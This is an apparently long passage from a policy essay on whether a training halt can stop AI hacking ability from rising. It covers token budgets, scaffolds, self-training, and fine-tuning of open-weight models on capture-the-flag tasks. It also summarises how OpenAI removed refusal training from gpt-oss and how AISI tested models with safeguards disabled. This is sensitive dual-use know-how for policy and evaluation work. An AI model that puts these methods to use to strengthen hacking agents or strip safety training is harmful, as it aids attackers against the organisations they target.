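These numbers don't show a fivefold gain in hacking ability, for several reasons. An enhancement often helps with only one kind of task, whereas extra training compute tends to help with many. People who publish an enhancement may choose benchmarks on which it does well. A compute-equivalent gain can also be huge because extra training compute barely improves the benchmark score. For one combination of cleaned data and majority voting on a mathematics test, a simple extrapolation gave a gain of 1.2 million, and Davidson and colleagues say that some such estimates look implausibly high. None of the examples they converted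 was a hacking test. For agents, the measure often can't be calculated, because a bare model can't do the task at all and so provides no baseline.

The 2023 figures are also out of date. In an appendix, Davidson and colleagues found smaller gains from step-by-step prompting on more recent models. Guo and colleagues describe a wider shift in which developers train planning, tool use, checking and error recovery into the weights. Prompting a model to reason step by step adds little if it has already been trained to do so. Some post-training enhancements have therefore become part of training, which a halt would stop. During a halt, engineers could still invent scaffolds, but developers could no longer train the best ideas into the next model.

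### What $36 of computing added to a hacking agent

The experiment by Wei and colleagues, mostly at Princeton University, comes closest to measuring these gains for hacking under a fixed budget. They studied how far an attacker could improve an agent using only the agent itself, without human expertise, outside information or a stronger model. They used Qwen2.5-Coder, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters, in a scaffold built for capture-the-flag puzzles.

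The puzzles came from InterCode CTF, a collection of 100 tasks from a competition for high-school students. Wei and colleagues removed ten that could not work in their setup, for example because a server had gone offline. They divided the remaining 90 into 54 development puzzles, on which the attacker could practise, and 36 test puzzles, with a similar mix of difficulty in each group. The budget was eight hours on an H100, a type of processor used for AI, which costs less than $36 to rent. They tried five ways to spend it:

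- **Repeated attempts.** The budget covered up to 33 attempts of 20 turns each.
- **Longer attempts.** On single attempts, the gains stopped at 40 turns.
- **Prompt refinement.** After each failure, the model read the record of what it had done and wrote advice for its next attempt. The budget covered up to 15 rounds.
- **Self-training.** The attacker fine-tuned the model on its own successful attempts at the development puzzles.
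- **Workflow refinement.** The model proposed new versions of the agent's working loop, and the attacker kept whichever did best on the development puzzles.

The unimproved agent solved a test puzzle on its first attempt 58% of the time. Within the budget, prompt refinement was the best method, raising the success rate by more than 40% in relative terms, to about 81% or higher.

Most of that gain came from having several attempts, and the rewritten prompts added little. After ten rounds of prompt refinement, an average of 6.7 of the 36 puzzles remained unsolved, compared with 7.3 after ten plain attempts (success rates of roughly 81% and 80%). Prompt refinement is still worth doing because it takes only one additional request to the model per round, but the headline figure mainly reflects retries on a task with a clear signal of success.

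An attacker who gets only one attempt at a live system has to improve the AI beforehand. Self-training and workflow refinement are meant for this case, and both worked to some degree. New versions of the workflow beat the original, though their scores varied a lot from round to round. The model designed these changes to its own scaffold, so this kind of gain does not depend entirely on skilled engineers.

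Self-training needed little material. In one run through the development puzzles, the agent produced 33 successful attempts, which Wei and colleagues split into 181 short training examples. The whole process took 7.1 of the eight processor-hours, including 4.3 for fine-tuning. After five passes through the examples, the model did better than the original on unseen test puzzles, whether it had one attempt or many. After ten passes, it did better on first attempts at the development puzzles but worse when it had many attempts, because its answers had become less varied. Unlike the other four methods, self-training changes the weights, so an attacker needs the weights or some way to have them fine-tuned.

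These were easy puzzles, and the model is well behind current ones. Raising the limit from 10 turns to 30 helped little on harder puzzles. It reduced the average number of failures only from 38.0 to 37.5 on Cybench, which then had 40 tasks, and from 194.9 to 193.2 on the New York University set of 200. So extra turns that recover many near misses may do very little for tasks far beyond a model's ability. But the experiment understates what an attacker could do in one respect, because Wei and colleagues ruled out web access, expert advice and hand-written prompts. They say that real attackers could use more sophisticated methods.

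### The dispute over AISLE's small models

Some security companies claim much more for scaffolds. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown flaws in important software, and gave only selected organisations access to the model. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort argued that the lasting advantage in AI security lies in the system around the model. Fort was writing for AISLE, which has a commercial interest in this conclusion because it runs its own AI system for finding and patching flaws.

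Fort reports tests on two of the flaws that Anthropic had showcased. AISLE cut out the vulnerable code, added some context, and sent it to eight small or inexpensive models in single requests with no tools. All eight recognised the flaw in FreeBSD, an operating system, including a model that uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time and costs $0.11 per million tokens. The second flaw, in OpenBSD, had gone unnoticed for 27 years, and finding it requires careful reasoning about how numbers overflow. One model worked out the whole chain and another worked out part of it. A third, which had judged the FreeBSD flaw correctly, called the OpenBSD code robust.

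After publication, a reader pointed out that one of the small models also reported the FreeBSD flaw in the patched code. AISLE then ran six models three times on each version. They flagged the vulnerable code in all 18 runs and wrongly flagged the patched code in 12 of 18. Only one model was right every time. Fort takes this as further evidence for his view, because the surrounding system has to filter out the false alarms. But it also weakens the original result, since a model that flags nearly everything is likely to flag the vulnerable code too.

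Critics focused on how much help the models had received. The essay *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* notes that AISLE supplied the relevant code, context and hints. In the forum discussion *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found*, one commenter points out that searching a million lines of code for a flaw is a different task from finding it in three lines. Fort partly agrees, writing that the tests do not show that open models could find and exploit the FreeBSD flaw from start to finish, only that they can do much of the reasoning once someone has isolated the code.

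The tests also used no scaffold, so they can't show how much a scaffold adds. They show that small models can do one step of the work if something else has done the searching. The dispute is about whether a cheap system can search hundreds of thousands of files without overwhelming its users with false alarms.

AISLE's record is better evidence. Fort reports that AISLE found more than 180 flaws, confirmed by outsiders, in over 30 projects, including 15 in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. According to Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026), AISLE also found six of 18 recently disclosed flaws in curl, a very common program for transferring data. This is good evidence that its system works, but AISLE used a range of models, including Anthropic's, and a count of flaws does not show how much of the success came from the system and how much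 from the models.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) separates finding a flaw from building a working exploit for it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks, which mostly measure exploit building, and put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the existing trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. Epoch could not tell whether the model was also ahead of the trend at finding flaws. The number of serious flaws reported by 21 large organisations rose to 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same spending. When the maintainers of curl tried Mythos Preview, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw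 no sign that it did better than earlier tools.

Both sides could accept a distinction between finding flaws and exploiting them. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* notes that AISLE's report and a second one with similar findings leave open the possibility that Mythos is better at building exploits. Axios writes that some security tools already rival Mythos at both finding and exploiting unknown flaws, but the curl figures support only the claim about finding them. OpenAI's Critical threshold requires both abilities, across many well-protected systems. A cheap model in a good scaffold that reliably finds flaws would be a serious matter for anyone whose software contains them, but that alone would not meet the threshold.

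### Whether stronger models gain less

If scaffolds mainly make up for weaknesses in models, they should help less as models improve. There is some evidence of this in software engineering. Hu and colleagues took results from the public leaderboard of SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software bugs. OpenHands, a large scaffold with many features, beat mini-SWE-agent by 13.6 points when both ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and by 5.5 points with the stronger Claude 4 Sonnet.

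Part of that decline is unavoidable, because a stronger model leaves fewer bugs for a scaffold to help with. But the elaborate scaffold also fixed a smaller share of the bugs that the simple one missed, about 29% with the older model and 16% with the newer one. Two other scaffolds on the leaderboard showed the same decline.

Hu and colleagues then ran their own comparison, testing five Qwen and five DeepSeek open-weight models in mini-SWE-agent and in OpenCode, a full-featured commercial-style scaffold, on three benchmarks. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of bug repairs, OpenCode's lead over mini-SWE-agent fell from about 6 points with the weakest Qwen model to 2.67 with the strongest. Among the DeepSeek models, OpenCode helped the middle ones most. It did little for the weakest and made almost no difference to the strongest, which scored 34.3% in OpenCode and 33.7% in mini-SWE-agent.

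The pattern reversed on ProgramBench, which asks for a whole program, and GitTaskBench, which sets varied tasks that the agent has to complete with the help of existing code. On both, OpenCode reliably helped the stronger models but not the weaker ones. On the full ProgramBench set, OpenCode added 8.80 points for Qwen3.7-Max and 7.34 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and Anthropic's Claude Code added slightly more. Hu and colleagues suggest that bug repair follows a fairly fixed routine with small edits, and that developers may have trained recent models specifically for it. Long, open-ended tasks leave more for a scaffold to organise, but only a capable model can follow the structure it provides.

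At least among these models, therefore, stronger models gain less from scaffolds on short, familiar tasks but not on long, open-ended ones. Hu and colleagues also cut the turn limit on ProgramBench from 1,000 to 300 and ran every model with extended reasoning switched off, so the results may differ for models in normal use.

Li and colleagues tested stronger models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra. They ran each model in four scaffolds, and also ran the Claude and GPT models in their developers' own scaffolds. The table shows the lowest and highest scores on their hardest benchmark, 63 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.

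| Model | Lowest score (scaffold) | Highest score (scaffold) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49.2% (OpenHands) | 60.3% (PI) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% (PI) | 57.1% (OpenHands) |
| GLM-5.3 | 31.7% (PI) | 42.9% (DeepSeek Harness) |
| Kimi K3 | 11.1% (OpenHands and PI) | 28.6% (openJiuwen) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.2% (OpenHands) | 9.5% (DeepSeek Harness) |

Each score counts one run per task, so a gap of a few tasks could be chance. Claude Opus 5, one of the strongest models available in 2026, had a gap of 17 tasks out of 63 between two ordinary scaffolds, which nearly doubled its score and is too large to dismiss. Astra did best in PI, a sparse scaffold that leaves most decisions to the model, as expected if strong models need less help. But Claude Opus 5 did worst in PI, so a scaffold's benefit seems to depend on how well it suits the particular model as well as on the model's strength.

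This affects how to read a developer's own tests, such as OpenAI's laboratory attacks with Astra in Codex. On the three benchmarks Li and colleagues used, Codex was never the best scaffold for Astra and trailed the best by 2 to 5 points. A gap that small matters mainly for a model just below a threshold. On Terminal-Bench 4, Claude Opus 5 also scored 8 points higher in OpenHands than in Claude Code.

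None of these comparisons involved hacking, and I know of no controlled study in which weak and strong models attempted the same hacking tasks with both simple and elaborate scaffolds.

The closest evidence comes from Happe and Cito. Their scaffold, Cochise, has 630 lines of code, and comparable tools have 3 to 15 times as much core code. They ran it with Claude Opus 4.7 and the much cheaper Gemini 3 Flash against Game of Active Directory, a practice network of Windows servers split into three domains (groups of machines under one administration). Each model took over at least one domain in all five of its runs and all three domains in three of them.

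Happe and Cito say that earlier research on automated penetration testing went through the same change, as simpler scaffolds with better models replaced complicated ones. They expect a given task to need less and less scaffolding. Citing earlier work, they add that smaller models still benefit from more structure when an attack spans several machines.

Happe and Cito's own trials also show that a scaffold can be too simple. In pilot runs on the same network, mini-SWE-agent managed the first break-in but did not get through the later stages. They attribute this to its having no way to manage a long operation, and they present it as one observation about one model in one scaffold. Both models came close to beating the practice network completely, so it leaves little room for a more elaborate scaffold to show an advantage.

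The software results suggest that the benefit of a better scaffold may depend on the kind of hacking test. Capture-the-flag puzzles are short and familiar, like bug repairs, and strong models may need little help with them. Cyber ranges are closer to the long, open-ended tasks where elaborate scaffolds still helped the strongest models. AISI used a simple scaffold for its time horizons and counts both the scaffold and the token cap as artificial constraints on those results. If the comparison with software holds, the simple scaffold would limit results most on long attacks by the most capable models.

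## Further training of released weights by other people

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train their own copy further on tasks they choose, without the developer's agreement or knowledge. Unlike using extra tokens or better scaffolds, this changes the model's weights. A rule against training could cover this work or exempt it, and the choice matters more if the gains are large.

### How people train a model to hack

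Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model. In supervised fine-tuning, engineers collect records of successful attempts at a task and adjust the weights to make the model more likely to take similar steps. The records can come from people, a stronger model (the teacher) or the model itself, as in the Princeton self-training experiment.

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks during training. Joshua Saxe, who started the team at Meta that tested advanced models for hacking ability, describes the process in an interview with ChinaTalk, a podcast and newsletter. Developers have thousands of copies of a model attempt a set of tasks, see which copies succeed, and update the weights to make the successful behaviour more common. They repeat this for weeks or months.

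Both methods depend on knowing which attempts worked. Capture-the-flag puzzles suit training, as they suit retries, because a program can check the flag without a human marker. Practice material is also plentiful, because competitors publish their solutions and some universities keep old puzzles running. Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo*, turned 658 puzzles from one such archive into isolated practice environments. An expert can take an hour to set up one puzzle by hand. The team's software, which uses a language model to write the configuration files, took half a second per puzzle on average, and 98% of the results passed automatic checks.

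A captured flag shows that the agent got in, but not whether a defender would have noticed. Training on flags alone therefore does little to teach a model to avoid detection.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. Before the release, its researchers tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make the larger one. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical attacker with technical expertise, good reinforcement learning software and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. This attacker could not have built a model like gpt-oss from scratch but could afford a lot of further training.

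The researchers first trained the model to stop refusing unsafe requests by rewarding it for complying. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, with little loss of general ability. This made no difference on the hacking tests, because the original model had never refused them.

The researchers then trained the model by reinforcement learning on 264 capture-the-flag puzzles, which were high-school level, college level or uncategorised. The model worked in a terminal with security tools installed and could browse the web, except for sites that carried solutions. The researchers used Cybench to decide when to stop training, and kept a separate set of professional puzzles and five small cyber ranges for the final test.

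The comparison model was o3, which OpenAI hosts and had judged to be below its High level. On the professional puzzles, the fine-tuned model did slightly better than the original, but the difference was within the margin of error. Every version of gpt-oss scored below o3. On the cyber ranges, all the models scored zero unless they received hints.

Other methods did little better. The researchers tried supervised fine-tuning on successful attempts by a precursor of o3, and a scaffold that proposed several next steps and picked one, but neither added more than four percentage points. They also estimated from a fitted curve that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional puzzle to solve 75% of them. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's internal safety group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model did not reach High in cybersecurity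 even after this training.

Wallace and colleagues explain the small gain by how the model failed. It wasted time on slow commands, made mistakes with its tools, and gave up too early on promising approaches. These are weaknesses in general agent skills, which OpenAI had already trained extensively before release, so a few hundred more puzzles added little. An open-weight model with less of that training might gain more, as might one that had the general skills but lacked specific hacking knowledge.

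A small training set also limited the effort. It covered cryptography well but had no examples of unknown flaws in real software. The scaffolds were simple, and the researchers cite earlier work in which more elaborate ones did better. The cyber ranges were so hard for these models that they could have hidden a real improvement, since a model that gets further than before but still fails scores zero both times. OpenAI was deciding whether to release the model, so it had an interest in a reassuring answer, although it published the test's weaknesses alongside the result. Wallace and colleagues warn that if progress continues at a similar rate, even small open models may reach High.

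Their conclusion is about one model from mid-2025, and people who fine-tune open-weight models now can start from stronger ones. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched a leading closed model from about four months earlier on AISI's short hacking tasks, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. AISI had not tuned GLM-5.2 for those tests.

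### Gains on other open-weight models

Other researchers have reported much larger gains, mostly on weaker models. In *Cyber-Zero*, Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained several open-weight models without running any real puzzles. They took 6,188 published solutions and had one copy of a DeepSeek model play the competitor while another copy imitated the computer's responses. They kept the simulated sessions that ended with the right flag, which gave them 9,464 training examples. The table shows the percentage of puzzles solved on the first attempt, before and after fine-tuning, for three sizes of Qwen3, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba.

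| Qwen3 model | High-school puzzles (91) | University puzzles (192) | Professional puzzles (40) | All 323 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 41.8 to 64.8 | 1.6 to 6.3 | 5.0 to 10.0 | 13.3 to 23.2 |
| 14 billion | 60.4 to 73.6 | 2.6 to 9.9 | 12.5 to 20.0 | 20.1 to 29.1 |
| 32 billion | 65.9 to 82.4 | 4.7 to 13.5 | 5.0 to 17.5 | 22.0 to 33.4 |

After fine-tuning, the smallest model did slightly better overall than the largest had before fine-tuning. If the two learned from similar amounts of text, the largest took about four times as much compute to train, so on Davidson and colleagues' measure the fine-tuning was equivalent to at least a fourfold increase in training compute on these puzzles. Even after fine-tuning, the largest model failed more than 80% of the university and professional puzzles. Its score on the professional set rose from two of the 40 puzzles to seven.

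The fine-tuning took little compute. Zhuo and colleagues capped each example at 32,768 tokens and went through the set twice, so the training covered at most about 620 million tokens. A model of this size is normally trained on trillions, so the fine-tuning used less than 0.1% of the original compute. That figure excludes the compute the DeepSeek model used to write the examples.

The CTF-Dojo experiment got nearly the same gain as *Cyber-Zero* from far less training data. It used 486 records, all from attempts that captured a real flag in a working environment. Training on them raised the 32-billion-parameter model's score by 9.9 points to 31.9%, compared with a gain of 11.4 points in *Cyber-Zero*. Either verified examples are more useful than simulated ones, or most of the benefit comes from the first few hundred examples.

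Small projects had produced similar effects before. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) lists Cipher, a 7-billion-parameter model from 2024 that matched the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 after being fine-tuned on 300 published solutions from a hacking practice site. The survey also lists two 2025 projects that used reinforcement learning on capture-the-flag puzzles.

The largest claims come from *Feyospace-v1* (Li, W and colleagues, 2026), in which a seven-person team fine-tuned three newer Qwen models on 164,269 records, most of them from security tasks. The team reports average gains of 23.76% on CyberGym, a test in which agents reproduce known flaws in real software, and 10.49% on capture-the-flag puzzles, though these could be percentage points or relative gains. The team's best model reached 63.24% on CyberGym, which they say put it tenth on the official leaderboard on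 1 September 2026. The gains are self-reported and need independent confirmation. If they are correct, a small group can now bring a model that fits on modest hardware close to the leading models on at least one hacking test.

All of these gains except those from reinforcement learning came from imitation, which is limited by the ability of the model being imitated. The best models in *Cyber-Zero* and the CTF-Dojo study performed about as well as the DeepSeek model that had produced much of their training material. During a halt, people could use the strongest existing models as teachers for weaker open-weight ones, which would narrow the gap between them. To get past the teachers, they would need reinforcement learning or material from human experts. OpenAI's test, the most thorough public attempt at reinforcement learning on an open-weight model, produced almost no gain.

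### Saxe's argument about states

ChinaTalk introduces its interview with Saxe as covering how states will train open-weight models such as GLM and Kimi into "billion-dollar cyber weapons". Saxe (2026) gives a fuller argument, about attackers in general, in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*. He argues that open-weight models are only a few months behind closed ones, and that attackers can make them more useful for attacks than closed models by removing their safety training and adding what he calls "gain-of-function fine-tuning". He also thinks attackers are unlikely to rely heavily on closed models, because the companies that run them can monitor and block their users.

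There is good evidence that people can strip out safety training. OpenAI did it to gpt-oss with little effort, and Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) makes the same point about GLM-5.2. The evidence that further training adds hacking ability is mixed, with gains ranging from almost nothing for gpt-oss to about 10 points for older Qwen models. None of these experiments produced an open-weight model better at hacking than the best closed model.

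Saxe's claim doesn't depend on that, however. An attacker might reasonably prefer a weaker model that nobody monitors to a stronger one whose developer can cut off access during an operation. For such an attacker, even a small gain from fine-tuning adds to an advantage the model already has.

The public experiments are least informative about attacks by states. An intelligence agency could spend far more than the attacker OpenAI imagined, and it may have years of private records of real intrusions. That money and data could produce much larger gains, but nobody has published a measurement of such gains, so the "billion-dollar" figure is a forecast. Saxe also writes that a skilled, well-funded team can already break into any organisation it wants. If he is right, a fine-tuned model would mainly let a state attack more targets at once.

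Saxe thinks that restricting models won't stop capabilities from spreading, and he wants American companies to release stronger open-weight models so that defenders don't depend on Chinese ones. He has co-founded a security company, Abundant Security. If he is right, some of the gains would continue during a halt, in places where no developer can stop them.

### Whether a cheap fine-tune counts as training

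Suppose a developer trains an open-weight model with 10^26 operations. Somebody else then fine-tunes it with 10^23 operations, or 0.1% of the original compute, and its score on a hacking test rises from 20% to 40%. Existing rules and proposals differ on who, if anyone, is responsible for the result.

The European Union's AI Act puts duties on the provider of a general-purpose model. In guidelines of July 2025, the European Commission suggested that someone who modifies a model becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. In the example, that would be about 3.3 × 10^25 operations, more than 300 times what the fine-tuner used. For modifiers who can't find out the original figure, the guidelines use a third of the level at which the Act presumes systemic risk, or about 3.3 × 10^24, which is still 33 times what the fine-tuner used. The doubled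 score makes no difference under either test. The Commission was mainly deciding who has to document a model, and exempting small modifiers makes sense for that purpose. A halt that used the same thresholds would permit every fine-tuning experiment described above.

California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. A fine-tune of such a model would have counted as a new covered model only if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Any other fine-tune would have been a "covered model derivative". The original developer would have had to take reasonable care that neither the model nor its derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as very damaging cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

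If the model in the example had been just over the bill's compute and cost limits, the fine-tuned copy would have counted as a derivative. The bill would not have forbidden the fine-tuning, but it would have required the developer to consider it before releasing the weights, much as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. The bill would not have covered the Qwen models in *Cyber-Zero*, which were trained with far less compute than the bill's limit.

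The FRONTIER Act, a more recent bill in the US Congress, would apply its full licensing scheme only to companies above very large revenue and AI spending thresholds, according to *AI #179 Part 2* by the blogger thezvi, who had not yet studied the bill in detail. A seven-person team would fall outside the full scheme whatever its model could do.

The simplest rule for a halt would count any change to the weights as training. It would cover the example, but also every company that fine-tunes a model to answer customer emails. The rule would be fairly easy to apply to hosted models, because only the developer can change their weights or offer fine-tuning as a service. It would be nearly unenforceable for open-weight models. The Princeton self-training run, for instance, took about seven hours on one rented processor. The rule would also still allow someone to double the same score with a better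 scaffold.

Lowering the compute limit would reduce the number of harmless cases, but the limit also has to specify what to count. *Feyospace-v1* notes that obtaining and filtering the teacher's records can take more computing than training the student on them. In that case, a rule that counts only the operations used to update the weights would miss most of the computing. The rule would also need to add up successive rounds of training, or someone could split a large fine-tune into many small ones.

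A halt could instead prohibit any further training that takes a model over the cyber threshold. This rule would target the danger most directly, and it would take the model's starting score into account. Going from 5% to 10% on Cybench means solving two more puzzles, whereas doubling a score of 40% might take a model over the threshold. But somebody has to test the fine-tuned model, and a person who wants a hacking tool will not submit it. The original developer is the only party that a regulator can reliably reach, and the developer can act only before it publishes the weights. At that point, it would have to estimate how far other people could improve the model with methods that may not exist yet.

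## Does a later crossing make the halt pointless?

While a training halt was in force, people could still run existing models for longer, build better scaffolds and train open-weight models further. Some people take this to mean that a halt would be pointless. Their argument has five premises:

1. A fixed model's hacking ability rises after its training ends.
2. The rise can carry the model over the cyber threshold.
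3. A training halt does not stop the rise.
4. A late crossing does as much harm as a crossing by a new model.
5. A halt has a point only if it prevents the crossing.

There is good evidence that a model's hacking ability rises after training ends, and a halt would not prevent most of that rise. The argument that a later crossing makes the halt pointless is weaker on how far a fixed model can improve, and its weakest part is the assumption that a halt has only one purpose.

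### What rises when the weights stay the same

The same model weights solve more hacking tasks with more tokens, and usually still more with a suitable scaffold. This is the best-supported part of the argument, but it depends on what "ability" means.

Suppose the cyber threshold refers to what a model can do with the best scaffold anyone will ever build. A fixed model's ability then never rises, and better scaffolds only reveal more of it. A model that seems to cross the threshold a year after training actually crossed it during training, and the testers missed it. Under this definition, late crossings reflect a flaw in the tests and the trigger, which a trigger that caught the model in time would fix.

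If the threshold refers to what a model can do in the scaffolds that exist today, its ability does rise, but it can also fall. OpenAI's Critical level concerns attacks on hardened systems, and defenders keep changing those systems. A fixed model's built-in knowledge of software goes out of date as the software is patched, although web access makes up for some of that. Nobody seems to have measured how fast a fixed model loses ability this way, so it would be unwise to count on the decline.

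### Elicitation gains compared with new models

In AISI's tests on The Last Ones, ten times the token budget let Opus 4.6 complete up to 59% more steps, or about six extra, while 18 months of new models added about eight. By this rough comparison, raising the token budget looks nearly as powerful as training.

The comparison probably overstates the effect of extra tokens, because the newest model made the six-step gain. If a tenfold budget had also let GPT-4o complete 59% more steps, it would have gone from 1.7 to 2.7. At that rate it would need about 6,000 times the tokens, or 60 billion per attempt, to match Opus 4.6 at 10 million. Even this estimate probably overstates how much old models gain from more tokens. McFadyen and colleagues found that Sonnet 4.5, the oldest model in their data for this range, stopped improving well within the 100 million tokens allowed, apparently because it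 had reached the limit of its ability.

McFadyen and colleagues also looked at why newer models do better. They counted a task as within a model's reach if the model solved it in at least two of five runs. On AISI's hacking puzzles, newer models had more tasks within reach, especially hard ones, and solved those tasks more consistently. Extra tokens let a model finish tasks already within its reach, and training seems to be the main way to bring new tasks within reach. But they measured reach with one simple scaffold, so some tasks that looked out of reach may not be.

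Irregular's tests of Astra before release measure the gain from a single model generation. The table shows average success rates from Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. FrontierCyber sets security objectives on real software and hardware, and CyScenarioBench is the set of ten long attacks.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, medium | 15% | 30% |
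| FrontierCyber, hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, elite | 0% | 0% |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |

AISI's example of token scaling implies a gain of about five percentage points per doubling of the token budget. If that rate applied to CyScenarioBench, GPT-5.6 Sol would need about six doublings, or 64 times the tokens, to close its 32-point gap with Astra. The rate comes from different tasks, so this is only a rough guide.

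Token budgets of that size may be affordable. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do* reports AISI's estimate that an agent needs millions of tokens for a task that takes an expert an hour, and billions for one that takes a week. In AISI's latest range test, a typical successful run used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, or about $2.30 per million. At that price, a billion tokens costs about $2,300, which many criminal groups could afford. It is less clear whether an older model would do anything useful with that many tokens.

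OpenAI has taken a stronger step than adding a new scaffold to a model below the Critical threshold, which is to train it further. In August 2026 it released GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.6 Sol trained further to find unknown flaws and build exploits. According to Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers' requests far less often* (2026), it beat GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitGym. OpenAI's researchers also used it to find two unknown flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine that an attacker could combine to escape the browser's protections. OpenAI still rated it High, below Critical.

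This is evidence that a model one generation behind can stay below the cyber threshold even after its developer trains it for hacking. But it is one case, and OpenAI rated its own model. It also tested the model before launch, so the rating does not cover scaffolds people build later.

Some models can therefore cross the threshold without further training, but others probably cannot. A model just below the threshold might need only a larger budget. A model a full generation below it would need a larger gain than most measured improvements in elicitation have produced, although one scaffold change nearly doubled Claude Opus 5's score on command-line tasks.

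### The Zero Energy test

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports results for three OpenAI models on its hardest cyber range so far, a simulated network with stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. The newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, and OpenAI also rated it Critical.

Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with SpecterOps, a US security company, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security design, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*. The network has three separate groups of Windows systems, for corporate, management and research work. Its protections include a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and security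 software on the machines. Each model started without login details on a machine connected to the network and had to gain administrator control of the research systems. AISI told each model the goal but nothing about how to reach it.

| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
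| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | | |

A fault in AISI's infrastructure cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*). The range took five months to build, and AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

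The two Astra models did some of their own security research during the runs. They formed hypotheses, designed experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges.

An error in the range's router made the task easier than AISI had planned. The models could reach protected internal services from the start, without first breaking into outward-facing machines. AISI called this "a position of assumed compromise" (quoted in Mathur, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*). The test therefore measured what the models could do once inside a network, not whether they could get in. AISI plans to test both starting positions in the next version.

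AISI also switched off the safeguards that make the public models refuse such requests. This is the right way to test whether a model has crossed a cyber threshold, because the threshold concerns ability, but the results don't measure what an ordinary OpenAI customer could do.

According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test*, AISI says the results "should be read as a floor, not a ceiling". A better scaffold, a bigger budget or a person steering the agent could improve them. This seems right about the models' ability on a range like Zero Energy, but the range was easier to break into than a well-run company would be. It had no security team watching for intruders, its software was missing recent patches, and AISI had turned off one of Windows' protections for technical reasons. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in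 AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation.

### Why GPT-5.6 Sol's failure does not prove a ceiling

One success shows that a model can do a task, but a failure shows only that it did not do it with that scaffold, budget and number of attempts. AISI says that GPT-5.6 Sol might succeed with more time, more computing power or a different setup, according to Infobae's *Dos modelos de OpenAI vulneraron solos una red simulada* (2026).

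Chance is part of the reason. If a model fails 12 times in a row, its true success rate could still be as high as about 22%, since a model with that rate would fail all 12 about one time in twenty. At that rate, an attacker who could keep retrying would need fewer than five attempts on average.

The scaffold matters more. In Happe and Cito's practice network, a model running in mini-SWE-agent got no further than the first break-in, while models in their own small scaffold took over most of the network. Someone who had seen only the mini-SWE-agent run might have concluded that AI agents could not handle long intrusions. Testers can't prove a ceiling on a model's hacking ability, because they would have to rule out every scaffold that anyone could write.

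Evaluators can collect evidence about whether a model is likely to cross the threshold later. A later crossing is less likely if the model's results stop improving with larger token budgets in several scaffolds built on different principles. Records of failed runs also help, because a model that got stuck at the final step when a command timed out is much closer to success than one that never understood the network.

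### Two models with the same score

Suppose a halt begins when any model solves 50% of a hacking test at 10 million tokens per attempt. Models A and B both solve 40%, so neither triggers it. At 100 million tokens, A solves 42% and B solves 65%.

Under the trigger, A and B count as equally safe. Over the following year, people who use A get a slightly better hacking tool than the testers saw, while those who use B get one well past the threshold. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models usually pull further ahead of older ones at large budgets, so a newer model that ties with an older one on a small-budget test is more likely to resemble B.

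Testers could tell A and B apart by running both at the larger budget. But if B's advantage appears only in a kind of scaffold that nobody has invented yet, no test available at the time could distinguish them.

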